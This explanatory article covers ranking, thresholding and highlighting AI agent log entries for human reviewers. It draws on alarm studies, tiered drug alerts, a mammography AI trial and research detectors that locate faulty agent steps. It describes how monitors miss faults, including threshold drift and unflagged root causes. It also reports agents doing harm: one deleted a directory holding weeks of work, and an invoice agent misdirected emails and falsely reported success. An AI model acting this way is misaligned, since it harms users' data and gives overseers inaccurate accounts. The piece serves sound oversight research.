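The idea of an "attention-weighted display" is older than the term, which is not settled and is unrelated to the attention weights inside a neural network. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Doyle, Chien and colleagues argued in *Attention focussing and anomaly detection in real-time systems monitoring* (1993) that more information does not always help people who monitor a system in real time, because overload in a complex emergency can keep them from reacting quickly and correctly. They used observations and a model of the system to measure the relative importance of each sensor's data, and focused operators' attention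 accordingly.

Albrecht-Buehler's dissertation introduced "heed", a scale of how much attention a situation needs. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a server administrator may learn about a full disk only once it is full. With heed, the administrator sets a lower limit for each reading, below which it can be ignored, and an upper limit, above which it needs attention. Heed rises between the two. If the limits are 80% and 95% full and heed rises linearly, a disk that is 90% full has a heed of two-thirds.

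Users can combine readings with logical operators, for example to raise heed when a server is busy and no backup is running. The display shows past changes in heed and forecasts future ones. Users can open a combined reading to see its parts, or drag a slider to change the limits. Albrecht-Buehler built displays for four test subjects, who monitored servers, a business's finances, an online community and the risk of disease outbreaks at a veterinary clinic. Because the jobs and displays all differed, the trials can't show whether heed works better than ordinary alarms.

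In a long list, position is the strongest way to show the estimate because the reviewer starts at the top, but sorting by need breaks up the order of events. Stanton and Stammers found in 1998 that a list in time order works best for tasks that require reasoning about time. Understanding an agent's log often requires such reasoning, as with entries 3 and 4 of the invoice log. The display can instead keep the log in time order and show the estimate with colour, or rank whole runs and keep the entries within each run in time order.

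A good display may also need to show which items are getting worse. In one experiment, 24 students viewed the energy use of 24 cleaning robots on a screen and picked the one that would reach a critical level next. They were more accurate with icons that turned bold as a reading worsened than with ordinary line graphs. But line graphs that also marked worsening readings did about as well, so the marking probably mattered more than the choice between icons and graphs. The icons' designers ran the experiment.

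### Expected loss saved per minute

To rank entries, a firm has to decide what "need for review" means. One definition is the loss that a minute of reading can be expected to prevent. Write *p* for the chance that an entry contains a fault, *L* for the loss the fault would cause, *r* for the chance that review prevents that loss, and *t* for the reading time. Then

priority = (*p* × *L* × *r*) / *t*.

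Take two entries, and assume that review always prevents the loss, so that *r* is 1.

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 60% | 5% |
| Loss if there is one | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Reading time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected loss saved | 0.6 hours | 5 hours |
| Saved per minute of reading | 0.3 hours (18 minutes) | 1 hour |

An anomaly score measures how unusual an entry is compared with normal behaviour, so it ranks A first if unusual entries are also the most likely to be faulty. Expected loss saved per minute ranks B first by a wide margin. Both entries are well worth reading under the earlier rule for opening an alert, so the order matters only when the reviewer may not get to both.

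The ranking holds even if the estimates are fairly far off. B stays ahead unless its true loss is below 30 hours, its true chance of a fault is below 1.5%, or review has less than a 30% chance of preventing the loss. If B describes an email that the agent has already sent, *r* could easily be that low, and A should come first.

Near the end of a shift, reading in this order can save fewer hours than another choice of entries. Suppose the reviewer has five minutes left, and a third entry, C, takes one minute to read and would save 2 hours. C has the highest priority, but reading it leaves only four minutes, which is not enough for B. Reading C and A would save 2.6 hours, while reading B alone would save 5. The problem is small when the reviewer has a full day and dozens of short entries.

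A moderately accurate ranking can still help a lot. When the reviewer checks 72 of the 109 alerts at random, the 37 unchecked alerts contain about three real faults a day. Suppose a ranking places a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one four times in five. If the scores of real and false alerts follow bell curves of equal width, the bottom 37 would contain only about one real fault every two days. At 10 hours per fault, that saves about 25 hours of work a day without any extra reading.

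An opinion article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues against ranking by anomaly scores alone, because a large deviation in a system that the mission doesn't need can wait, while a slight drift in a vital one should be reviewed. It gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Control of the steering had moved between stations on the bridge without the helmsman realising, and the crew missed this even though the system held the information.

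The accident illustrates the argument only loosely, because no anomaly score had ranked the information low. American investigators found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The article has no data on whether operators do better with rankings based on consequences, so the case for them depends mainly on the arithmetic.

### Alarms that show how likely they are

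Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a simple form of graded display in 1988. As Albrecht-Buehler describes it, people followed a moving target with a mouse while sets of four three-digit numbers occasionally appeared at the bottom of the screen. They had to decide whether the numbers came from a distribution with an average of 3 or from the signal distribution, which had an average of 4. An automated detector classified the same numbers and reported the result through the colour of the cursor or a synthesised voice. The result had two levels of likelihood in some tests and four in others.

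People tracked the target better, judged more accurately and reacted faster with the detector, but four levels worked no better than two. The extra levels did no measurable harm either, which suggests that people could take in the added information with little difficulty.

Later tests gave mixed results on whether more levels help. *Fault diagnosis with multi state alarms* (2012) reports that people in a simulated nuclear control room performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted the three-state alarms more. But in four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic, Colcombe found that a third level did not make up for the harm done by a lower alert threshold. More false alarms made people worse at a tracking task and a memory task, even when each alert showed how likely it was to be real.

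An experiment in Berlin helps explain why extra levels may add little. Sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies and deciding whether to repair containers of product. A new container arrived every six seconds, and 30% were faulty. The students could not inspect the containers, so they had to rely on the alarm alone. Each student used one of four alarm systems and knew how often its alerts were right. All four systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

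| System | Share of alerts that were real, by level | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, low threshold | 43% | Answered some of the alerts |
| Three states | 29%, 88% | Answered some of the warnings and nearly all of the alarms |
| Four states | 18%, 50%, 88% | Mostly ignored the lowest level and answered nearly all of the highest |
| Two states, high threshold | 69% | Answered nearly all of the alerts |

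The students with the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest faulty containers and told faulty from sound most accurately. This surprised the researchers because that alarm itself missed the most faulty containers. Based on the alarms' settings, it would have missed about 8 of every 30, compared with about 1 for the low-threshold alarm. But a student who answered the low-threshold alarm's alerts only as often as they were correct would have answered 43% of them and let 17 or 18 of the 30 faulty containers through.

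The four-level system came second, and beat the low-threshold alarm at telling faulty from sound. But many of the students who had it in effect treated its four levels as two. Ten of the 14 ignored most of the lowest-level warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones.

A firm could therefore get much of the benefit of grading by raising the threshold. In a log, however, a higher threshold would remove doubtful entries that a reviewer could open and investigate, so low-ranked entries are worth keeping if the reviewer has time to look at some of them. This drawback did not arise in Berlin, because a student who ignored a low-level warning had no other way to judge the container. Berlin also had a base rate of 30%, far higher than in most logs.

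### Drug alerts in tiers

Hospitals often rank drug-interaction alerts by severity, which corresponds to *L* in the formula. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that checked prescriptions with the same service, only one of which sorted its alerts into tiers. A later review of drug alerts, *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

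Some of that gap could come from differences between the hospitals, since nobody assigned clinicians to one system or the other. The rate of exactly 100% may also reflect software that refuses an order until the doctor changes it, in which case even doctors who never read the alert will comply. Such a rule may well protect patients, but the result would then measure the effect of the block rather than attention to the ranking.

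Acceptance also differed sharply between tiers in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at a specialist hospital:

| Tier | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

Reminders, the lowest tier, made up 42% of the alerts, and staff disregarded almost all of them. This could be sensible, because the hospital used reminders for problems it considered minor. But, as with other override rates, the figures don't show how many of the ignored reminders mattered.

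Labeling an alert as severe does not always make people act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. One combination of blood thinners produced about half of the alerts. The software also searched too wide a time window for interactions and did not use patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. All of these alerts concerned interactions that could do serious harm, but the chance of harm in a given patient was often low, and ranking by severity alone does not account for that chance.

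Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. They were especially likely to override an alert about a drug the patient had already taken. Doctors who know that a patient tolerates a combination can estimate *p* better than the software can.

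### A risk score in breast screening

The best evidence that a ranking can direct reviewers' time comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe it in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In one group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is normal practice.

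*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after follow-up.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
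|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the trial's closest equivalent to a count of missed faults. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its target, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

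Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose by 6.7 percentage points, mostly because screening found more cancers in the AI group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (about 93 instead of 82), its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive.

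Ranking can explain why 44% fewer readings did so little harm to detection in the AI group, but it can hardly explain the 76 extra cancers found there. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, removing the second reader from the same number of scans at random would have led to about 21 missed cancers. A good ranking can prevent most of those misses, but giving only some scans a second reader should not find more cancers than giving every scan two readers, unless the lighter load keeps radiologists fresher.

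Besides deciding the number of readers, the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Readers first looked at these scans without the marks, then switched the marks on. Readers also knew each scan's score. The researchers intended this to make them need less evidence to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and more in low-risk ones. Signal detection theory recommends this shift in criterion when the base rate changes. The trial cannot separate the effects of the marks, the scores and the second readings.

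Radiologists were told to recall any woman whose scan scored in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was obviously a false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The trial differs from log review in that every scan had at least one reader. In earlier studies with the same AI system, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. If the same share held for the 262 cancers in the group without AI, a clinic that read only the scans scoring 10 would have missed 26 to 34 of them. A firm that reads only the top of a ranked log takes the same kind of risk, and it has no equivalent of the cancer registry that helps reveal what screening missed.

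All the scans were for the same disease, so the score mainly ranked them by *p*. A log ranking also has to compare losses as different as a misdirected email and a deleted database, and MASAI did not test that kind of comparison.

### Wrong estimates of loss

A firm can check its estimate of *p* against past alerts, but it usually has to guess *L*. Hospitals have worked on the equivalent problem for years without solving it. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* drew on a panel of experts and found no agreement on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. The companies that supply the ratings don't have the patient's records, so they rate each interaction for a generic case. One panellist thought an interaction should count as more severe when a safer drug is easily available, because the risk is then harder to justify.

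Losses from an agent's mistakes depend on context in the same way. Deleting a table does no harm in a test database but may destroy weeks of work in a live one, even if the command is identical. The Cove argues that such weights have to change with the situation, because a sensor that doesn't matter in transit may be vital in combat. It proposes that operators and engineers set the weights, that each alert show the reason for its ranking, and that the operator be able to override the ranking. In a log, an entry might be marked "ranked high: live customer data, no backup", and a reviewer who knows that a backup was made last night could move it down.

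Guesses about very rare disasters can distort the whole list. If someone enters a one-in-100,000 chance of a million-hour loss, the expected loss is 10 hours, twice that of entry B. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is only six minutes, and nobody can tell from experience which figure is right. A firm could instead use permission limits for actions that risk such disasters, and reserve the ranking for losses it has some basis for estimating.

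### Entries that nobody reads

A reviewer who has time for 72 alerts a day will never reach the 73rd if at least 72 new ones with higher scores arrive each morning. Computer scientists call this starvation when it happens to tasks waiting for a processor, and a common remedy is to raise a task's priority the longer it waits. The formula, by contrast, lowers the priority of most log entries as they wait, because the chance that review can still prevent the loss falls over time.

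If the estimates are good, leaving low-ranked entries unread may be the right use of the reviewer's time, but the firm can't check the estimates using only the entries its reviewers read. Suppose the software gives payments to a certain supplier a 0.01% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 2%. The payments stay at the bottom of the list, so no one opens them or reports the faults that would correct the estimate. The firm may learn of the mistake only when the supplier complains. Reading a small random sample of low-ranked entries would reveal such errors, but would leave less time for the top of the list.

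Displaying a low rank also gives a reviewer who opens the entry reason to demand stronger evidence before questioning it, as the MASAI radiologists were supposed to do with low-risk scans. This saves effort when the rank is right, but it can lead the reviewer to miss a fault in an entry that was ranked too low. Showing sampled entries without their ranks would avoid this.

### Lists that move while someone is reading

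Updating the ranking as events arrive keeps it accurate, but it can make the list hard to use. If a new entry appears at the top just as the reviewer clicks the third row, the click lands on what was the second. This wastes a few seconds in a log, but in a list of approval prompts the reviewer could allow an action they had not read. Constant movement also makes it easy for reviewers to lose track of which entries they have reviewed.

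Small changes in the estimates may make two entries with nearly equal scores swap places several times a minute, although the order in which the reviewer reads them hardly matters. Alarm engineers solve a similar problem with a deadband, and a ranked list could use one too by moving an entry above its neighbour only when its score is, say, 20% higher. The display could also hold the visible rows still until the reviewer finishes an entry, and show a note if more urgent ones are waiting. An entry that needs a decision before the agent acts might justify an interruption.

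Keeping items in fixed places and changing their colour avoids the movement altogether. This suits a screen with 24 robots better than a log with thousands of entries, most of them off screen. None of the experiments above tested a list that reorders itself while people read it, so these remedies are reasonable guesses.

### The missing test on agent logs

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing ranked agent logs with the same logs in time order. The Cumulative Consent Ledger improved what reviewers knew about a single request but did not help them choose which request to read first. The case for ranking agent logs therefore relies on the arithmetic and experience with alarms, prescriptions and scans.

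A useful experiment would give reviewers too little time to read a whole log and randomly assign them to one of three versions: time order, ranked order, or time order with the ranking shown in colour. The third version would show whether the ranking helps reviewers more than breaking up the sequence of events hurts them. The log would need to include some faults that the software had ranked near the bottom. If every fault were near the top, the ranked version would almost certainly do best, and the experiment could not measure how many faults the ranking causes reviewers to miss.

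## How software finds anomalous log entries

To rank log entries, software must estimate how likely each one is to be faulty, and it usually derives this estimate from an anomaly score. A conventional program often reports an error at the point where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of an agent's early bad decision may only appear many steps later.

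Most detectors split the log into events, describe each event and some of its context, and get a standard for what is normal from past logs or a person. They then score how far each event departs from that standard and flag the events whose scores exceed a threshold.

### Four detectors on one log

Suppose the invoice agent had completed 200 runs without a known fault before the run in which it emailed the wrong Hartley. Suppose also that the invoice file for that run arrived in a new format, so the agent had to convert it.

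| Entry | Detail | Earlier runs with such an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice file | New format | 200 |
| Convert the file | All 412 rows intact | 0 |
| Select overdue invoices | 23 rows | 200 |
| Look up addresses | One missing | 200 |
| Search old correspondence | Takes the first of two matches | 60 |
| Fill in the template | 23 drafts | 200 |
| Send the emails | 23 accepted | 200 |
| Write the closing report | "Reminders sent to all 23" | 200 |

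The conversion is new but harmless. The fault began with the search, which looks routine because the agent searches old correspondence whenever an address is missing.

A fixed rule flags only what its author thought to prohibit. A rule that flags tool errors would find nothing here. A rule that flags any email whose recipient's name differs from the name on the invoice would catch the mistake before the emails went out, but only if someone had foreseen this kind of mix-up.

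A frequency count flags rare events. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of an event that occurred in *n* of 200 runs as (*n* + 1) / 202. The score can be the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, in bits. The conversion scores 7.7 bits, the search 1.7, and every other entry less than 0.01. A detector with a threshold of 5 bits flags only the conversion, which is harmless.

A third kind of detector predicts the next event from the ones before it. DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues published in 2017, trained a neural network on logs of normal operation and flagged any entry that was not among the most likely to come next. This catches events in the wrong order, such as an agent sending emails before it has looked up the addresses. But it rates the Hartley search as even more normal, at 0.02 bits, because the agent searched old correspondence next in all 60 earlier runs with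 a missing address.

A language model can read the log and flag suspect steps without earlier runs to compare them with. It might flag the mismatch between Hartley Ltd and Hartley & Sons. It might also flag the closing report, which contains the false statement but isn't where the fault began.

| Detector | What counts as normal | File conversion | Hartley search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Anything that breaks no rule | No alert | Alert if someone wrote the right rule |
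| Frequency count | Events common in earlier runs | 7.7 bits, alert | 1.7 bits, no alert |
| Next-event prediction | Events that usually come next | 7.7 bits, alert | 0.02 bits, no alert |
| Language model | Actions that make sense for the task | Probably no alert | Possible alert, perhaps on a later entry |

How the software describes events matters as much as how it scores them. Suppose the software also recorded the number of matches, and each of the 60 earlier searches had found exactly one. A search with two matches would then score 6 bits and raise an alert. But if the software recorded every number, the 412 rows and 23 drafts would also look new, and the detector would flag most of the log.

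### Unusual entries and harmful ones

Real agents also do harm through steps that look ordinary. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, destroying the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation. Clearing space is a common response to a full disk, and the agent then finished its task. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so a detector trained on successful runs could have learned to treat the deletion as normal.

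In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple anomaly score called perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. They used Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs in which people have marked the step where each failure began. Perplexity picked out the right step in about 4% of the shorter runs, which is worse than choosing a step at random, and in about 8% of the longer ones.

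### Learning from successful runs

Few firms have many failed runs with the faulty steps marked, but any firm with working agents has successful runs. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called OAT only on successful runs, then used it to find faulty steps in runs known to have failed.

OAT starts with the activations of a language model, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It averages them over each step and compresses the result to 64 numbers, so that a run becomes a path through a 64-dimensional space. A small neural network learns how these paths move in successful runs. It uses a neural controlled differential equation, in which the expected direction at each point depends partly on how the run has actually moved, because there may be several good ways to complete a task. The anomaly score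 of a step is

*e* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the step's actual position *h* and the position *ĥ* that the network reconstructs.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that limits false alarms without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The user sets aside some successful runs, scores their steps, and chooses α, the share of correct steps that the detector may flag by mistake. With nine scores and an α of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score. If a new correct step resembles the first nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

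Yeh and colleagues used an α of 20% and about 21 set-aside runs, which contained roughly 150 steps in total. The guarantee does not set a minimum catch rate. It may also fail for sound steps in a failed run, because these often follow a mistake and so may not resemble steps from successful runs.

The researchers tested OAT on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They had marked every step that contributed to each failure, and the runs averaged seven steps.

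| Method | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at random | 28% | 25% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 naming suspect steps | 22% | 18% | 0.18 |
| Isolation Forest | 31% | 69% | 0.41 |
| OAT, three highest scores | 32% | 71% | 0.42 |
| OAT, conformal threshold | 44% | 48% | 0.44 |

F1 combines precision and catch rate in one number that is high only when both are. OAT did best, but GPT-5 was a weak baseline because it did worse than random choice. Isolation Forest, an older method that scores each step separately and ignores the path, came close to OAT's F1. Using the path seems to have helped mainly with precision.

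OAT was also only modestly good at separating faulty steps from sound ones. It scored a faulty step above a sound one in the same run about 63% of the time, compared with the 80% assumed in the ranking example. OAT's clearest advantage is speed, as it took about a second per run, including computing the activations, while GPT-5 took 40 seconds.

### A root cause just below the threshold

In one of the failed runs, a user asked for the transactions of a cryptocurrency discussed in a certain paper. At step 4, the agent's search returned an irrelevant paper. At step 5, the agent noted that this paper did not focus on any one coin, but decided to count both Ethereum and Bitcoin transactions. It wrote faulty code at step 6 and gave a wrong answer at step 7.

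The last three steps all scored high, but only step 6 exceeded the threshold. The decision at step 5, which was the root cause, scored just below it. A reviewer who saw only the flagged step might correct the code and get an accurate count for two coins that the user had never asked about. Displaying the scores of neighbouring steps would have shown that step 5 was nearly as suspicious.

In another run, the agent failed to find the right tool at step 1. OAT gave that step a low score and flagged step 11, where the agent wrote that it could not open the file. On Who&When, OAT's highest-scoring step came after the first decisive error in half of the runs.

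Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this problem "downstream contamination": later steps inherit a mistake and can look worse than the step that introduced it. Their method, SOAP, passes some of the suspicion back. If *S* is a step's own score and *B* is the weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it, the corrected score is

*S* + γ*B*,

where γ is between 0 and 1. The weights come from the language model's attention, which indicates how much it draws on an earlier step when it processes a later one. In one run, the uncorrected score was highest at the final turn, which only restated a wrong answer. The correction moved the peak back four steps, to where an agent had misread a program. On the shorter Who&When runs, it raised the share of correctly located failures from 39% to 48%. On a larger collection it made almost no difference (61.4% to 61.8%).

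A language model can also trace the dependencies explicitly. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps use the results of which others, picks out suspicious steps, and traces their causes and effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the answer at step 19 gave five shared films instead of six. The table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison.

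### How often software finds the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. Its labels mark the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. According to Yeh and colleagues, even advanced reasoning models at first identified that step in fewer than 15% of runs.

Accuracy has improved since then, but it varies widely between test sets. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six test sets, counting an answer as correct only if the method's top choice was exactly the labelled step.

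| Test set | Random step | OAT | GPT-5.6 Luna, checking step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | 16% | 10% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, team designed by hand | 6% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 4% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 17% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 31% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 16% | 64% | 91% |

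OAT did worse than random guessing on four of the six sets. This measure suits it badly because its designers meant it to mark a group of contributing steps rather than name the first one. When Yeh and colleagues let it mark three steps per run on Who&When, the group included the labelled step 45% of the time. Still, OAT's top score is an unreliable guide to where a failure began.

ReCast trains a small network on failed runs with labelled steps. For AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro, it was trained on other runs from the same collection, which helps explain its scores of 84% and 91%. Who&When Pro also contains errors that researchers inserted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better on Who&When Pro too, without such training.

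*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether language models lack the ability to locate failures or fail to express what they have encoded. *ReCast* uses activations from Qwen3.5-27B. When Jin and colleagues simply asked that model to check each step, it found 32% and 17% of the failures in the two parts of Who&When, while ReCast found 45% and 33%. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that does not reach the model's answers, although ReCast also had labelled examples to learn from.

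With its best model, DeFA named the exact step in 53% of all Who&When runs and came within three steps in 72%. More than two-thirds of these runs have at most ten steps, and a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of those steps. An approximate location may still be enough for a reviewer who reads the surrounding entries anyway.

Mistakes in long runs remain hard to find. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in software and computer-use runs averaging about 30 steps. The best of six leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better.

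Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* re-examined 88 Who&When runs and traced the fault to an earlier point than the label in 37 of them, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. An AI model did the re-examination, and no one has measured how well it agrees with human annotators. The problem is more clear-cut in runs where the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, which a simple text search found in 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-designed team. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the agent labelled as at fault is not the coordinator.

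### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. The detector from the 10,000-entry example flagged 1% of sound entries and caught 90% of the faults. If its scores for sound and faulty entries follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold has these daily effects, with five minutes to check an alert and ten hours lost to each missed fault:

| Sound entries flagged | False alarms | Faults missed, of 10 | Hours spent checking | Hours lost to missed faults | Total hours |
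|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 0.03 | 167 | 0.3 | 168 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.25 | 42 | 2.5 | 45 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 30 | 32 |

The total is lowest when the detector flags about 0.8% of sound entries. If each missed fault wasted 100 hours instead of ten, the best rate would be about 4%, and checking the alerts would take six reviewers. A firm with one reviewer who has six hours a day to check alerts could flag at most about 0.6%, however many hours each missed fault wasted.

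Yeh and colleagues chose an α of 20%, which makes sense for their task but would be far too high for this firm. They already knew that each run had failed, and at that rate a run of seven steps yields only one or two false alarms. They also tried 5% and 10%. With a larger α, they caught more of the faulty steps but with lower precision, and F1 stayed about the same.

### When normal behaviour changes

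A conformal threshold holds false alarms to the chosen rate only as long as new sound entries resemble the ones used to set it. Suppose the firm switches its agents to a new model that writes longer explanations, and this raises every anomaly score by one standard deviation. The detector that flagged 1% of sound entries would now flag about 9%, or 920 a day, an increase the firm would notice at once.

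If the new model's style lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms drop from 100 a day to about four, but the catch rate also falls, from 90% to 61%. So a sudden fall in alerts after a model change is as good a reason to check the threshold as a sudden rise.

Yeh and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained OAT on one model's runs and tested it on Who&When runs by another, GPT-4o. They adjusted the activations to match the overall spread of the training data and built in a component that dampens unfamiliar signals. Without that component, the chance that OAT scored the labelled step above another step fell from 76% to about 59%; guessing would give 50%.

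SOAP's accuracy fell less when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues built its reference from one collection of runs and tested it on another. It located 21% of failures in TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs when the reference came from the hand-designed team in Who&When, compared with 23% when the reference came from those same TraceElephant runs. Magentic-One produced both sets of runs, so this is a mild test of how SOAP handles a change in agent behaviour.

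A firm can reset the threshold using recent runs, and retrain the detector if the agents' tasks have changed. Both require runs known to be sound, but a run with an unnoticed fault can easily be among them. For example, in the version of the frequency count that records the number of matches, the first search with two matches scored 6 bits and raised an alert. If the reviewer dismisses that alert, the run joins the record as sound, and the next search with two matches scores just under 5 bits. That is below the threshold, so the agent could email the wrong customer again without raising an alert.

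## What highlighting does to a reader's search

Highlighting makes selected entries or passages in a log stand out while leaving everything else visible and in place. A correct highlight saves the reader most of the search. But readers also draw conclusions from the absence of a highlight, and they may read an unhighlighted entry less carefully than they would in a plain log.

In the invoice run with the new file format, a frequency count would highlight only the harmless file conversion. A reviewer who checked that entry might well close the log without reading the search three entries down that picked the wrong Hartley.

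### Finding a target that is known to be there

Early research on highlighting mostly measured how long people took to find a target. That time depends heavily on validity, the share of searches in which the target is highlighted. For logs with one fault each, validity is the share of faults that the software highlights.

Suppose a list has *N* items and the software highlights *h* of them. A reader checks the highlighted items first, then the others, and stops on finding the target. The average number of items checked is (*h* + 1)/2 if the target is highlighted and (*N* + *h* + 1)/2 if it isn't. Without highlighting, the average is (*N* + 1)/2. Highlighting therefore saves time whenever its validity, the probability that the target is highlighted, exceeds *h*/*N*, the share of items highlighted. With 10 of 100 items highlighted and a validity of 50%, the reader checks about 30 items on average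 instead of 50.

Fisher and Tan noted in 1987 that people can take longer to find a target with highlighting than without it, at least when the display holds few options. Their 1989 study found that the effect of highlighting depended on its type, its validity, and how likely people were to look at the highlighted items first. Philipsen reports in *Half valid colour highlighting and visual search in menu options* that some types of highlighting slowed the search at 50% validity, but colour did not.

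The model may explain why highlighting does worst on short lists. With one of five items highlighted and a validity of 50%, the reader makes 2.25 checks on average instead of 3. A mark that distracts the reader or makes the text harder to read can easily take more time than this saves. Highlighting can save more in a long log, especially one with a poor layout. *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, by Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues, compared valid, invalid and no highlighting on realistic Space Shuttle displays and found that valid highlighting helped people search the existing, poorly formatted screens.

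People who know what they are looking for keep searching if it isn't among the highlights. A log reviewer doesn't know how many faults there are, or whether there are any, so the last highlight is a natural place to stop. If the reviewer stops there, an invalid highlight can lead to a missed fault rather than a few extra seconds of searching.

### Targets that nobody expected

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned air vehicle while searching the terrain for camouflaged targets. Cues on the display marked some of the targets and were either 100% or 75% reliable.

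Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh calls this attentional tunneling and found that it depended on how reliable the cues were. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem with imperfect cues in a head-mounted display in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

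Agents' faults are often unexpected too. A firm might build a detector for misdirected emails, and an agent might then delete a backup by mistake. If the detector has been reliable, the reviewer has good reason to follow its highlights and less reason to look at the log line that records the deletion. A better detector misses fewer faults, but it may make the ones it misses harder to find.

### The share of faults that must be marked

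Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how many faults the software marks and how much the reader's search suffers elsewhere. Write *q* for the share of faults that are marked, *M* for the reader's catch rate on marked faults, and *U* for the catch rate on unmarked ones. Then

overall catch rate = *q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *U*.

If the same reader would catch a share *A* of the faults in a plain log, highlighting helps only when

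*q* > (*A* − *U*) / (*M* − *U*).

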